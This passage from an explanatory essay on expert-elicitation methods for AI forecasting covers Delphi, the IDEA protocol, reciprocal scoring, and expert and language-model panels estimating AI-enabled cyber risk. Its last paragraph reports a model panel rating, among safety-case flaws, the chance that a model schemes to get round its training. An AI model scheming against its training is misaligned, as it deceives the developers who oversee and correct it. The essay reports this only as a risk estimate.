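Groups' biases also change. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores in 2021. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the first year's results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and other experts had also underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found no such consistent error in a later survey, so trusting whoever expects the most progress, a sensible lesson from the earlier results, would have been unreliable there. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on a set of research mathematics problems (40%, against an actual 40.7%), too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%) and too high on a test of software repairs (88% against 80.9%).

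Superforecasters may even have changed places with experts. In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, their median date for a model that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was two years earlier than the experts' median. An analyst who had given experts more weight because of the 2022 results would have moved the combined date later. (The panels contain different people, and nobody yet knows which date is better.)

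### Near-term questions that divide the camps

If ordinary near-term questions don't separate the camps, the analyst could look for ones that do. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a measure for this, which they call the evidence ratio. Let X be the distant outcome and A a nearer event. Each forecaster gives the chance of X if A happens and the chance if it doesn't. The ratio is

|mean of P(X given A) − mean of P(X given not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation within the two sets of answers),

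where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. It is high when A would change the group's forecast of X a lot and forecasters agree on what the new forecast should be.

In their illustration, X is world economic growth of more than 15% a year by 2045. The forecasters give this a 45% chance if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and a 10% chance if it does not. If the average standard deviation were ten percentage points, the ratio would be about 3.5. For comparison, they also consider whether the Red Sox win the 2030 World Series, and because the growth forecast is 15% either way, the ratio is zero.

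A question with a high ratio is worth watching, but it may not settle the dispute. The camps could agree about both A and what A implies, and still disagree for reasons that come later. That seems to be roughly what happened when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI risk to find their main sources of disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two sides were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and that the near-term questions they identified accounted for only about one point of this gap. Even if one side forecast all of those questions correctly, nearly all of the dispute would remain.

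### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

When a question won't be resolved for decades, organisers can score forecasters on a substitute that is available now. The XPT did this with reciprocal scoring. In the basic design, organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can then score a prediction about 2100 as soon as both teams have answered.

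Reciprocal scoring relies on the idea that two careful teams with no way to coordinate have little to go on except the truth. If you think the chance of a pandemic is 5%, and that the other team is as thoughtful as yours, 5% is a natural guess for their median. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock report earlier experiments in which forecasts of other people's forecasts were often as accurate as direct forecasts of events, all of them near enough to check. They expect accuracy under both methods to fade as the horizon lengthens, and more slowly under reciprocal scoring, but they present this as a projection, not a finding.

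John Maynard Keynes described the main weakness in the 1930s, when he compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. The same thing could happen with AI dates. In a hypothetical case, everyone on both teams has seen a published median of 2050 for some milestone, and one forecaster also has private evidence that points to 2030. She weights the two equally, so her honest forecast is 2040.

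If 2040 is right, the private evidence of the other team's members should point to about 2040 on average. They also give half the weight to the published date of 2050, so she should expect their honest median to be about 2045. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives her a reason to answer 2045 instead of 2040. If she expects the other team to make the same adjustment, her best answer moves to 2047.5, and each further round of second-guessing moves it closer to 2050. In the end, everyone answers 2050 and the forecasts no longer reflect anyone's private evidence.

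Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recognise this danger and want rules that discourage collusion and lazy guessing. They write that "the unknowability of priors is critical", meaning that forecasters must not know each other's starting points. This is hard to ensure for AI milestones, because median dates from well-known surveys have been public for a decade. They also concede that teams may converge on a shared misconception, and call the measure a silver standard, compared with the gold standard of real outcomes.

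In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is fairly weak evidence that the lower estimates are more reliable, because the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Most of us assume that other people think somewhat as we do, so someone with an unusual view will tend to predict the group badly, even if she is right. The short-run results don't support that conclusion either, since accuracy on real outcomes was not associated with lower estimates.

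Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, in which organisers reward an answer according to how it relates to other people's answers. In the best-known method, Bayesian truth serum, each person gives her own opinion and predicts how common each opinion will be. She scores higher if her opinion is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of a panel says a milestone will arrive by 2035 and the average prediction was 20%, each "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and each "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

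People who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than others do, so each person should expect the group to underestimate how common her real view is. That gives her a reason to report that view. The method rewards sincerity whether or not the opinion is correct, so it could be more useful for polling researchers on what they believe than for choosing whose forecast to trust.

### What 23% meant

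LEAP uses panel votes to settle questions for which no measurement exists. Unlike reciprocal scoring, these votes don't allow forecasts to be scored early, so a forecast that depends on a vote in 2030 can't be scored until then.

LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute first reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected this, which shows how easily people misread such forecasts.

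Critics found two faults with the original wording. First, panelists will choose the scenario that most closely matches reality, so they could vote for "rapid" without any cures for cancer if the world looked more like that description than the other two. Second, one critic noted that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, not 55%.

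Nobody can recover the probability from the 23% without knowing how each expert expects colleagues to vote. Let p be an expert's probability that progress really is rapid, a the share she expects to vote "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to do so if it isn't. If she reports her average expectation, her answer is

pa + (1 − p)b.

Four hypothetical experts who all answer 23% could have quite different beliefs:

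| Share voting "rapid" if it is rapid (a) | Share voting "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Implied probability of rapid progress (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |

Only the first expert's answer equals her probability, and she expects colleagues who have disagreed about AI for years to vote unanimously. The calculation also assumes that experts averaged over the possible results. An expert who instead reported the most likely vote share could give rapid progress a 40% chance and still answer 5%, because she thinks it will probably get almost no votes.

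LEAP's AGI question avoids the second fault because it asks for the chance of a majority rather than a share of the vote. Asking for the chance that "rapid" will win the most votes would have avoided it here too, and LEAP could have scored those answers in the usual way once the panel had voted.

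## The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Unlike Cooke's method, which weights each expert's answers as given, the Delphi method lets experts revise their answers. They answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend that AI developers use the Delphi method to estimate how likely catastrophic risks are.

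### What Delphi changes about a meeting

When experts meet to make a joint forecast, the loudest or most senior person tends to have too much influence. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright describe four features of Delphi that are meant to prevent this and other problems with meetings.

Delphi panelists fill in questionnaires privately and anonymously, which reduces the influence of status. A junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and the others have to judge an argument without knowing who made it. Repeated rounds let panelists revise their answers without losing face. People in a meeting often defend a position because backing down in public is embarrassing, but a Delphi panelist can move a date by 20 years without anyone else knowing.

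Controlled feedback prevents talkative members from dominating. After each round, the facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half. In the classical version, the facilitator also asks anyone outside the middle half for reasons and passes them on without names. The group's forecast is the mean or median of the last round's estimates. Nobody has to agree to it, so members face no pressure to compromise.

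Rowe and Wright suggest using five to 20 experts with varied backgrounds and running about three rounds. Some people drop out after every round, and they may be the busiest members rather than the worst forecasters. The facilitator should stop when the answers are stable, even if they still differ. Holding more rounds to force a consensus is a mistake if the experts have good reasons to disagree.

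### The RAND forecasts of 1964

The RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, developed Delphi in the 1950s. Gordon and Helmer used it there to forecast up to 50 years ahead, and described the work in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They ran six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and about half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

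Answers could change a lot between rounds. The science panel was asked when drugs that change people's personalities would be widely used. Its median answer was 2050 at first, then 2000. Gordon and Helmer then told the panel that a minority expected a longer wait because the research had barely begun and the public would resist. The median then moved to 1983. They had also reworded the item along the way, so it is hard to say how much of the 67-year change came from what the panellists learned.

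Several of the automation panel's forecasts concern machine intelligence or its effects. Panelists thought each event had a 50% chance of happening by the date given.

| Forecast | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers widely make management-level decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Too vague to settle |
| A machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | No machine could do this by 2000 |
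| A direct link between brain and computer extends human intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Has not happened |
| International agreements use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone a basic living | 2024 | 2018–2100 | Had not happened by 2024 |

Gordon and Helmer also used the panels' answers to describe the world in particular years. For 1984, they described a world where automatic translation helps people communicate worldwide and sophisticated teaching machines are in general use. When 1984 came, a few organisations used machine translation for rough drafts and narrow subjects such as weather reports. Gordon and Helmer's description of 2000 includes "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

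The IQ forecast is the closest to a modern AI milestone, and it was about three decades too early. The panel's median date was 1990, 26 years after the study, but machines that could read IQ test questions and interpret the diagrams arrived only in the 2020s. For events the panelists expected before 2000, the date by which they were 90% confident was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median date. That ratio would put the 90% date for the IQ forecast at about 2011, which is still before such machines arrived.

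The panel had been more accurate one round earlier, when the median was 1995 and the middle half of answers ran from 1985 to 2025. The final round cut that range from 40 years to 16 and excluded the dates that turned out to be most accurate. Feedback may not be the only cause, though, because Gordon and Helmer had also added a note that the machine need only respond to printed questions. That made the milestone easier to reach, so it was reasonable to give an earlier date.

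(The panels were not always too optimistic about growth and change. The population panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, compared with actual figures of about 4.8 and 6.1 billion.)

Gordon and Helmer criticised their own study because panel membership kept changing, the rounds were too far apart, and perhaps most of the questions were ambiguous. They also thought they should have pressed dissenters harder for reasons and let the other panelists criticise those reasons.

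### Accuracy against meetings and averages

The experts who made a bad Delphi forecast in 1964 might have done worse in a meeting, so their forecast doesn't show that the method is bad. Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments comparing Delphi groups with ordinary discussion groups. The Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one. Two studies found no difference, and another had mixed results.

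Delphi also has to beat a simple average of separate estimates, which is much easier to obtain. It did better in 12 studies, worse in two and the same in two. However, only five of the 12 found clear, statistically significant gains, and two of those five may have used the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better only on most questions, only under certain conditions, or by a margin that could be due to chance.

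Two of those conditions matter for AI. Jolson and Rossow ran panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions. Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. If that holds for AI, more rounds might improve a panel's date for a milestone without improving its estimate of the chance that the milestone is never reached.

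Many of these studies compared a panel's last round with its own first round. This keeps the people the same, but they may have improved just by thinking about the question twice. The panelists were often students answering almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, with only an average as feedback. Rowe and Wright consider this a poor example of Delphi. They still recommend Delphi over a simple average, but they warn that the gain can be too small to justify the time and expense.

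Early critics of the Delphi method complained of badly worded questionnaires and superficial analysis. In his 1975 book *Delphi Critique*, Sackman suggested that the early Delphi researchers had too little background in social science to know how to test the method properly. Gordon and Helmer's remarks on their own questions support the complaint about wording.

### Information or conformity

Answers nearly always move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi study. Among the questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the range containing the middle half of answers typically shrank to five eighths of its original width. They had dropped some questions on which the panel disagreed widely at the start, so the true tendency to converge may have been weaker.

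The main objection to Delphi is that people may move towards the group because being the odd one out is uncomfortable, even when nobody can see them. Gordon and Helmer partly conceded this, claiming only that feedback replaces the pressure of a meeting with "the milder form of anonymous social pressure".

Defenders reply that moving towards the average can improve a forecast if the right people move. According to one theory, panelists who know more hold their position while those who know less drift towards the group. For example, three well-informed experts give 2040 for a milestone, and two others give 2060 and 2070. The average is 2050. If the three stay put and the other two each move halfway to the average, their new answers are 2055 and 2060, and the group's average becomes

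(2040 + 2040 + 2040 + 2055 + 2060) / 5 = 2047.

The forecast has moved towards the well-informed experts even though nobody has exchanged any arguments. But if the three who keep their estimates are just stubborn and wrong, the average moves towards them in the same way.

Rowe and Wright found some support for this theory in their own 1996 experiment. Panelists who were more accurate in the first round changed their estimates less afterwards, so the group average improved. A rival theory is that the least confident panelists change their estimates most, which would improve the average only if more confident panelists also knew more. In one earlier study, confident panelists changed their estimates less, but Rowe and Wright found no such link.

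Some experiments test the objection more directly by varying the feedback. In two studies, panelists who saw the group's answers did no better than panelists who just answered the questions again, and possibly did worse. This suggests that an average alone gives panelists little information and puts some pressure on them to conform. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave panelists either no feedback, means and medians, or other panelists' reasons without averages. Accuracy improved most among panelists who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The larger changes in the other two conditions did not tend to improve accuracy.

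The objection is therefore strong against Delphi studies that send back only a median, but much weaker against those that send back arguments. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, also treat feedback of reasons as the key to changing opinions for the better. Arguments don't guarantee agreement, however. For example, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly changed their views.

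### The IDEA protocol

If reasons are what help, there is a case for letting experts talk to each other. The IDEA protocol is a modified form of Delphi that includes a discussion but keeps the estimates private. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, set out its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert researches the question alone and gives a first estimate with reasons.
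2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone the first estimates. The experts then discuss their differences in person, by email or on a website, sharing evidence and checking that they all understand the question in the same way.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second estimate, which is strictly anonymous.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, by whatever rule she has chosen.

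The experts lose some anonymity in the second step, because people often reveal their estimates when they argue. Hanea and colleagues accept this so that the experts can have a proper conversation, and rely on the private second estimate to limit the damage. The group does not need to reach a consensus.

For a quantity such as a date, IDEA uses a four-part question. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and her best estimate, then says how confident she is that the true value lies between those bounds. The bounds come first because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. For the chance of a single event, IDEA uses only the first three parts.

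Because each expert chooses her own level of confidence, one person's range may be meant to contain the truth 60% of the time and another's 90%. The analyst therefore rescales all the ranges to a common level. If L, B and U are the lowest, best and highest values, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level, the usual linear rule gives

new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C, new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C.

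An expert might give 2030 as the best estimate for a milestone and be 60% sure that it will arrive between 2028 and 2034. Converting this to a 90% range multiplies the distance from 2030 to each end by 1.5 (90/60), which gives 2027 to 2036.

The rescaling rule is convenient but crude. Going from 50% to 90% confidence multiplies the width by 1.8, but the right factor for a bell-shaped distribution is about 2.4, so the least confident experts' ranges end up too narrow. Rescaling also misrepresents an expert's doubt that the milestone will ever arrive by converting it into a later upper bound.

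### Five experts and a laundry robot

Suppose an analyst asks five experts when a robot costing less than $20,000 will first fold a mixed basket of laundry as quickly and neatly as a hotel worker. The table shows hypothetical answers from before and after discussion, with every range rescaled to 90% confidence.

| Expert | Round 1: lowest, best, highest | Confidence | 90% range | Round 2: lowest, best, highest | Confidence | 90% range |
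|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2028, 2030, 2034 | 60% | 2027–2036 | 2028, 2033, 2043 | 75% | 2027–2045 |
| Emil | 2029, 2032, 2038 | 90% | 2029–2038 | 2030, 2033, 2039 | 90% | 2030–2039 |
| Farah | 2029, 2034, 2044 | 75% | 2028–2046 | 2029, 2034, 2044 | 75% | 2028–2046 |
| Goran | 2032, 2036, 2046 | 60% | 2030–2051 | 2032, 2036, 2046 | 60% | 2030–2051 |
| Hugo | 2038, 2048, 2068 | 75% | 2036–2072 | 2033, 2038, 2048 | 75% | 2032–2050 |

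In the discussion, Hugo says he was imagining a robot that could find the laundry in any home and put it away afterwards. The facilitator confirms that the test takes place at a table, and Hugo moves his best estimate ten years earlier. Dana had based her date on a company's video. Goran, who builds robot hands, explains that the robot in the video had practised on the same shirts and that its gripper alone costs more than $20,000. Dana adds three years to her best estimate and doubles the width of her range. Emil moves his estimate by one year and gives no reason.

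The best estimates spanned 18 years before the discussion and five years after it. Most of that change came from correcting Hugo's misreading, and Dana's share came from evidence. Emil may just be following the group. The facilitator should record the reasons for any change, because they can't be worked out from the estimates alone. Dana's wider range suggests more than conformity, since someone who was only conforming would have little reason to become less certain.

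If the analyst treats the best estimates as medians and averages the five distributions with equal weights, the combined median is 2035 in both rounds. The 95% quantile falls from 2065 to 2049, almost entirely because Hugo now understands the question. A Delphi facilitator who sent back only the median would probably have missed his mistake, although in the classical version the facilitator would have asked him for his reasons because his date was outside the middle half of the panel's dates.

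The analyst should use the second round for a forecast, but the first round is better for a poll of what roboticists believe, because other roboticists have not heard Goran's explanation. Hugo's first answer is useless for either purpose because he was answering a different question.

### What discussion did in a forecasting tournament

Burgman and his colleagues tested IDEA in the US intelligence forecasting tournament in which the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters. Over four years, 150 people, working in groups of about ten, each answered at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. The outcomes were usually known within a year. Participants ranged from self-taught specialists to intelligence analysts.

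Most participants' average Brier scores improved after discussion, and their ranges narrowed on average. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that a second attempt alone might explain the improvement, because the study had no control group that answered twice without discussion.

Hanea and colleagues found that participants who posted more comments, and who shared and read more material, had better scores. This is consistent with discussion helping, although conscientious people probably both comment more and forecast better. Activity had almost no relationship with the width of participants' ranges. The researchers suspect that people became more confident from seeing each other's ranges rather than from the discussion. If so, some of the added confidence was a kind of conformity, and analysts shouldn't treat narrower ranges in the second round as an improvement in themselves. Confidence was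 also a poor guide to accuracy in this tournament.

Older experiments also leave it unclear whether talking is better than exchanging written answers. Rowe and Wright compared Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which people estimate privately, talk face to face and estimate privately again, much as in IDEA. Two studies favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference. Most AI milestone questions are ambiguous, and for these discussion seems worth including because it can expose misunderstandings like Hugo's. If the wording is already precise and the experts live in different time zones, exchanging written reasons may work nearly as well.

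### Adding seed-based weights

IDEA doesn't specify how to combine the second-round estimates, so an analyst who adds seed questions to the questionnaire can use Cooke's weights in the last step. Cooke's scores require the same quantiles from everyone, so she also has to change the four-part question to ask directly for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, instead of letting experts choose their own confidence levels and rescaling their intervals afterwards.

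Whether the experts should discuss the seed questions is a harder choice. If they do, one well-informed member can improve everybody's answers, which makes the scores a weaker measure of what each expert knows. Without discussion, the scores measure how well people forecast alone, but the target forecasts come from people who have just listened to four colleagues. Scoring the seed answers from both rounds would show whether the same experts score highest before and after discussion.

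Discussion also makes the choice of weights less important. If one of the five laundry experts received all the weight based on their answers to the seed questions, the combined median could be anywhere from 2030 to 2048 in the first round, depending on the expert, but only from 2033 to 2038 in the second. The narrower range is reassuring because ten seed questions may be too few to identify the right expert, but it helps only if the experts converged for good reasons.

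Hanea and colleagues had enough data to test the combination in one year of the tournament, 2013–14. They applied Cooke's weights to a group of the previous year's best performers, who did not know they had been chosen for this. With equal weights, this group was already more accurate than the others, and performance weights improved its score slightly. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. The group had little room for improvement because the weakest forecasters had already been left out, so performance weights might help more on a panel of mixed ability.

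## Structured elicitation on AI so far

Researchers have begun to use IDEA and Delphi on questions about AI. In the most detailed work, which is about crime, panels estimated how much AI models help people who attack computer systems. The panels have been small, and none of the studies described here weighted experts by their performance on seed questions.

### From a hacking benchmark to a malware attack

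Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles taken from competitions. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts what a model's results on these puzzles imply for real attacks. In their scenario, a criminal group has used targeted emails to get into the systems of a large American company and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance that the group would manage this without a language model.

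The experts saw five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could reliably solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help.

Of the 20 people invited to the workshop, 11 accepted, nine attended, and two of those left after an hour. The workshop was online and lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each task. The experts spent half of each 15 minutes reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing it in one of two groups, and the rest revising it. Afterwards, the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, which the discussion had apparently not revealed. That left seven people for the first two tasks and five for the others.

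The published individual answers show how the groups came apart. These are the final estimates for the first four tasks:

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A, mean | Group B, mean | Everyone, mean | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% | 25.5% and 30% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% | 27% and 45% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% | 30% and 45% |
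| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% | 33% and 60% |

By the fourth task, the three remaining members of group A were within five points of each other, and both remaining members of group B said 33%. Nobody gave an answer near the overall mean of 48%. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that competition puzzles are isolated problems while real malware requires handling many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

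It is hard to tell whether the discussions caused the split. The groups had held only one discussion before they first answered the second task, and their answers already didn't overlap (35% to 55% in group A, 25% to 30% in group B). Random assignment alone would produce such a clean separation about 6% of the time. Moving one or two members between groups halfway through would have helped show whether people were following their colleagues or their own prior views.

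Discussion did lead one person in group B to lower their answer on the easiest task from 75% to 30%. The published record contains no rationale for either answer, so the person could have corrected a misreading or simply conformed to the group.

Murray and colleagues conclude that the leading models of 2024 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. They acknowledge the small sample and the short time. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Others wanted to know important details that the question left out: how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once.

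The researchers took unweighted averages of the experts' estimates and asked no seed questions, although these would have been easy to find. For example, they could have asked the experts to forecast how many Cybench tasks the next model from a given company would solve. This would have tested how well the experts understood the evidence they were using, though not their knowledge of criminals.

### A whole attack, and a panel for one scenario

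Later in 2025, many of the same researchers extended the approach from one step of an attack to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, covering everything from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model estimates

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

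The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each necessary step. To estimate how AI changes these factors, the researchers again asked what would follow if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty, this time using both Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, in which a criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom. Of the 43 people approached, nine took part. Each expert had to produce 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and give a best guess, bounds, a confidence level and reasons for each. The experts did this twice, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. The whole process takes weeks or months.

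To combine the answers, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly picked an expert at random, with equal chances, and used that person's answers for every factor. This weights the experts equally, but it has an advantage over averaging each factor separately because it keeps each expert's beliefs together. For example, an expert who expects many attacks may also expect most of them to fail.

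The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't go above 100% and estimates of quantities like this have no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder. In the combined forecast, the possibility of very large losses pulled the mean damage above the middle half of the simulated results.

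Murray and colleagues had no seed questions, so they could not directly check whether the experts' ranges were too narrow. Instead, they reasoned that an expert whose best guess is far from the group's should be less sure of it and give a wider range. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between distance from the group and width of range, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. This shows something about how experts respond to disagreement, but it is a poor measure of calibration, because an expert who confidently and correctly disagreed with the group would score badly. The researchers accept that all the experts could be far from the truth.

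Some answers were odd whatever the true values are. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline without AI. Another gave the same number for all five levels of difficulty. Seed questions might have shown whether these experts were careless or had an unusual theory, and a facilitator could have asked them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage, which seems right.

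### Delphi studies on the future of AI

Most Delphi studies of AI concern its use in a particular sector, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, argue that very few have dealt with how governments should regulate AI. They tried to fill this gap for Europe with a policy Delphi, a variant that maps the range of opinion on a policy question instead of seeking a forecast or a consensus.

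The researchers invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both, so the panel had 29 members in all. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The experts rated each outcome's likelihood on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and its desirability on another scale. They tended to rate the policies they found most desirable, such as giving citizens a larger say, as less likely.

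The study left out much of what might make Delphi improve a forecast. The second questionnaire referred only to general findings from the first, asked about different policies, and went to some people who had not answered before. Nobody revised an estimate after considering other people's reasons. That suits a study meant to collect arguments, but the ratings are not much use as forecasts. If one expert calls an outcome "likely" and means 60%, and another means 90%, nobody can tell from later events which of them was better calibrated.

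Other researchers have used Delphi to decide what to study. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda, 15 of 32 invited experts suggested questions and methods for AI forecasting and then rated them for importance and feasibility. The agenda therefore ranks research topics and contains no predicted dates that could be checked.

Delphi is also slow for a subject like AI. Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026), at the polling company Ipsos, carried out a Delphi study for the British government on how AI will change the skills people need. The work ran from November 2023 to March 2025, and the report came out in January 2026. A panel's view of AI can go out of date in much less than those 26 months.

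### Language models as panelists

Several teams have tried language models instead, because panels are slow and experts are scarce. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, say they explored this because too few people know both AI and the relevant danger. In the cyber study, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary security specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. This let them produce estimates for all nine scenarios, and one human expert then checked the results for implausible numbers.

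For the ransomware scenario, which had estimates from both the model and the human panel, the probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average. The model's estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If a model puts the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack each at half the human figure, its total is one eighth as large. In the actual comparison, the human panel's estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

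In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) go further and give every role to a language model. The researcher writes a briefing and five personas, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. The model answers separately as each persona, giving an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. A model acting as facilitator then summarises the estimates and main arguments without naming the personas, and they answer again. The panel's forecast is the mean or median of the estimates from the last round.

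Most of the quantities that interest risk analysts have no known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the personas on benchmark results, which do. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark, showed the personas the other agents' results, and asked for the missing number. These questions worked like seed questions, although nobody used them to set weights. On three benchmarks, panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the mean of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

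That is a good result for a narrow kind of question. The personas did well largely because they recognised the names of the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names and the benchmark, the correlation between estimate and truth on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. (A negative value is not as strange as it looks. Taking a high score out of a set lowers the average of what remains, so anyone who guesses near that average will tend to guess low when the truth is high.)

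Estimating a missing score among known ones is also easier than forecasting a milestone, which lies beyond all of them. On one benchmark, CyberGym, the largest error came where the hidden agent had beaten every agent the personas could see. The personas also answered only once, with no feedback, so the test did not cover the repeated rounds with feedback that define a Delphi. Their ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so the ranges were often too narrow or were not meant as 90% ranges.

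Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies with model panels. In the Cybench workshop, the two human groups had differed by 16.6 points on average over the five tasks. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of group A on average, and therefore at least 11.6 points from group B, so it matched one group of experts much more closely than the other. The Claude Opus 4.1 panel gave higher estimates than either group.

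In the ransomware study, both model panels gave surprisingly low figures for the size of a ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The panels' written reasons showed that most of the personas had started from the product of the two, $165,000 per attack, when the question was about the amount paid by those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's figure was within 6% of the human median. Being able to ask again is an advantage of the method, because nobody could have called nine busy experts back to answer one question. But a researcher who looks for ambiguity only where the models and the humans disagree will make them appear to agree more than they do. A fair check would also include rereading the questions on which they agreed.

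The models were less reliable guides to expert opinion further into the future. The third human study asked specialists how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both model panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the specialists. For 2300, one model panel's median was 2.6 times the other's.

### A pipeline for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and each part needs an estimate of how likely it is to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) built an automated Delphi to supply these estimates. Its 50 "experts" are all instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. They answer for up to five rounds and stop early if the standard deviation of their answers falls below ten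 percentage points.

The final forecast is a weighted average that gives more weight to experts whose answers change little from round to round, regardless of their accuracy. An instance that repeats the same wrong number in every round therefore outweighs one that starts out wrong and learns from the feedback. In Cooke's method, by contrast, weight depends on how an expert's probabilities compare with the truth.

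Barrett and colleagues tested the system on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions had known outcomes and were posted after the model's training data ended. The model panel was better calibrated than the website's users, even though many of the users' forecasts drew on months of later news. Its probabilities were also less extreme. However, calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who gave every question the overall share of yes answers as its probability would be perfectly calibrated.

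They then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in a safety case about cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including that developers have too little incentive to shut down a dangerous system. It gave the eighth, that a model schemes to get round its training, a probability of 19%. Each answer had a standard deviation of four to seven percentage points over ten runs.

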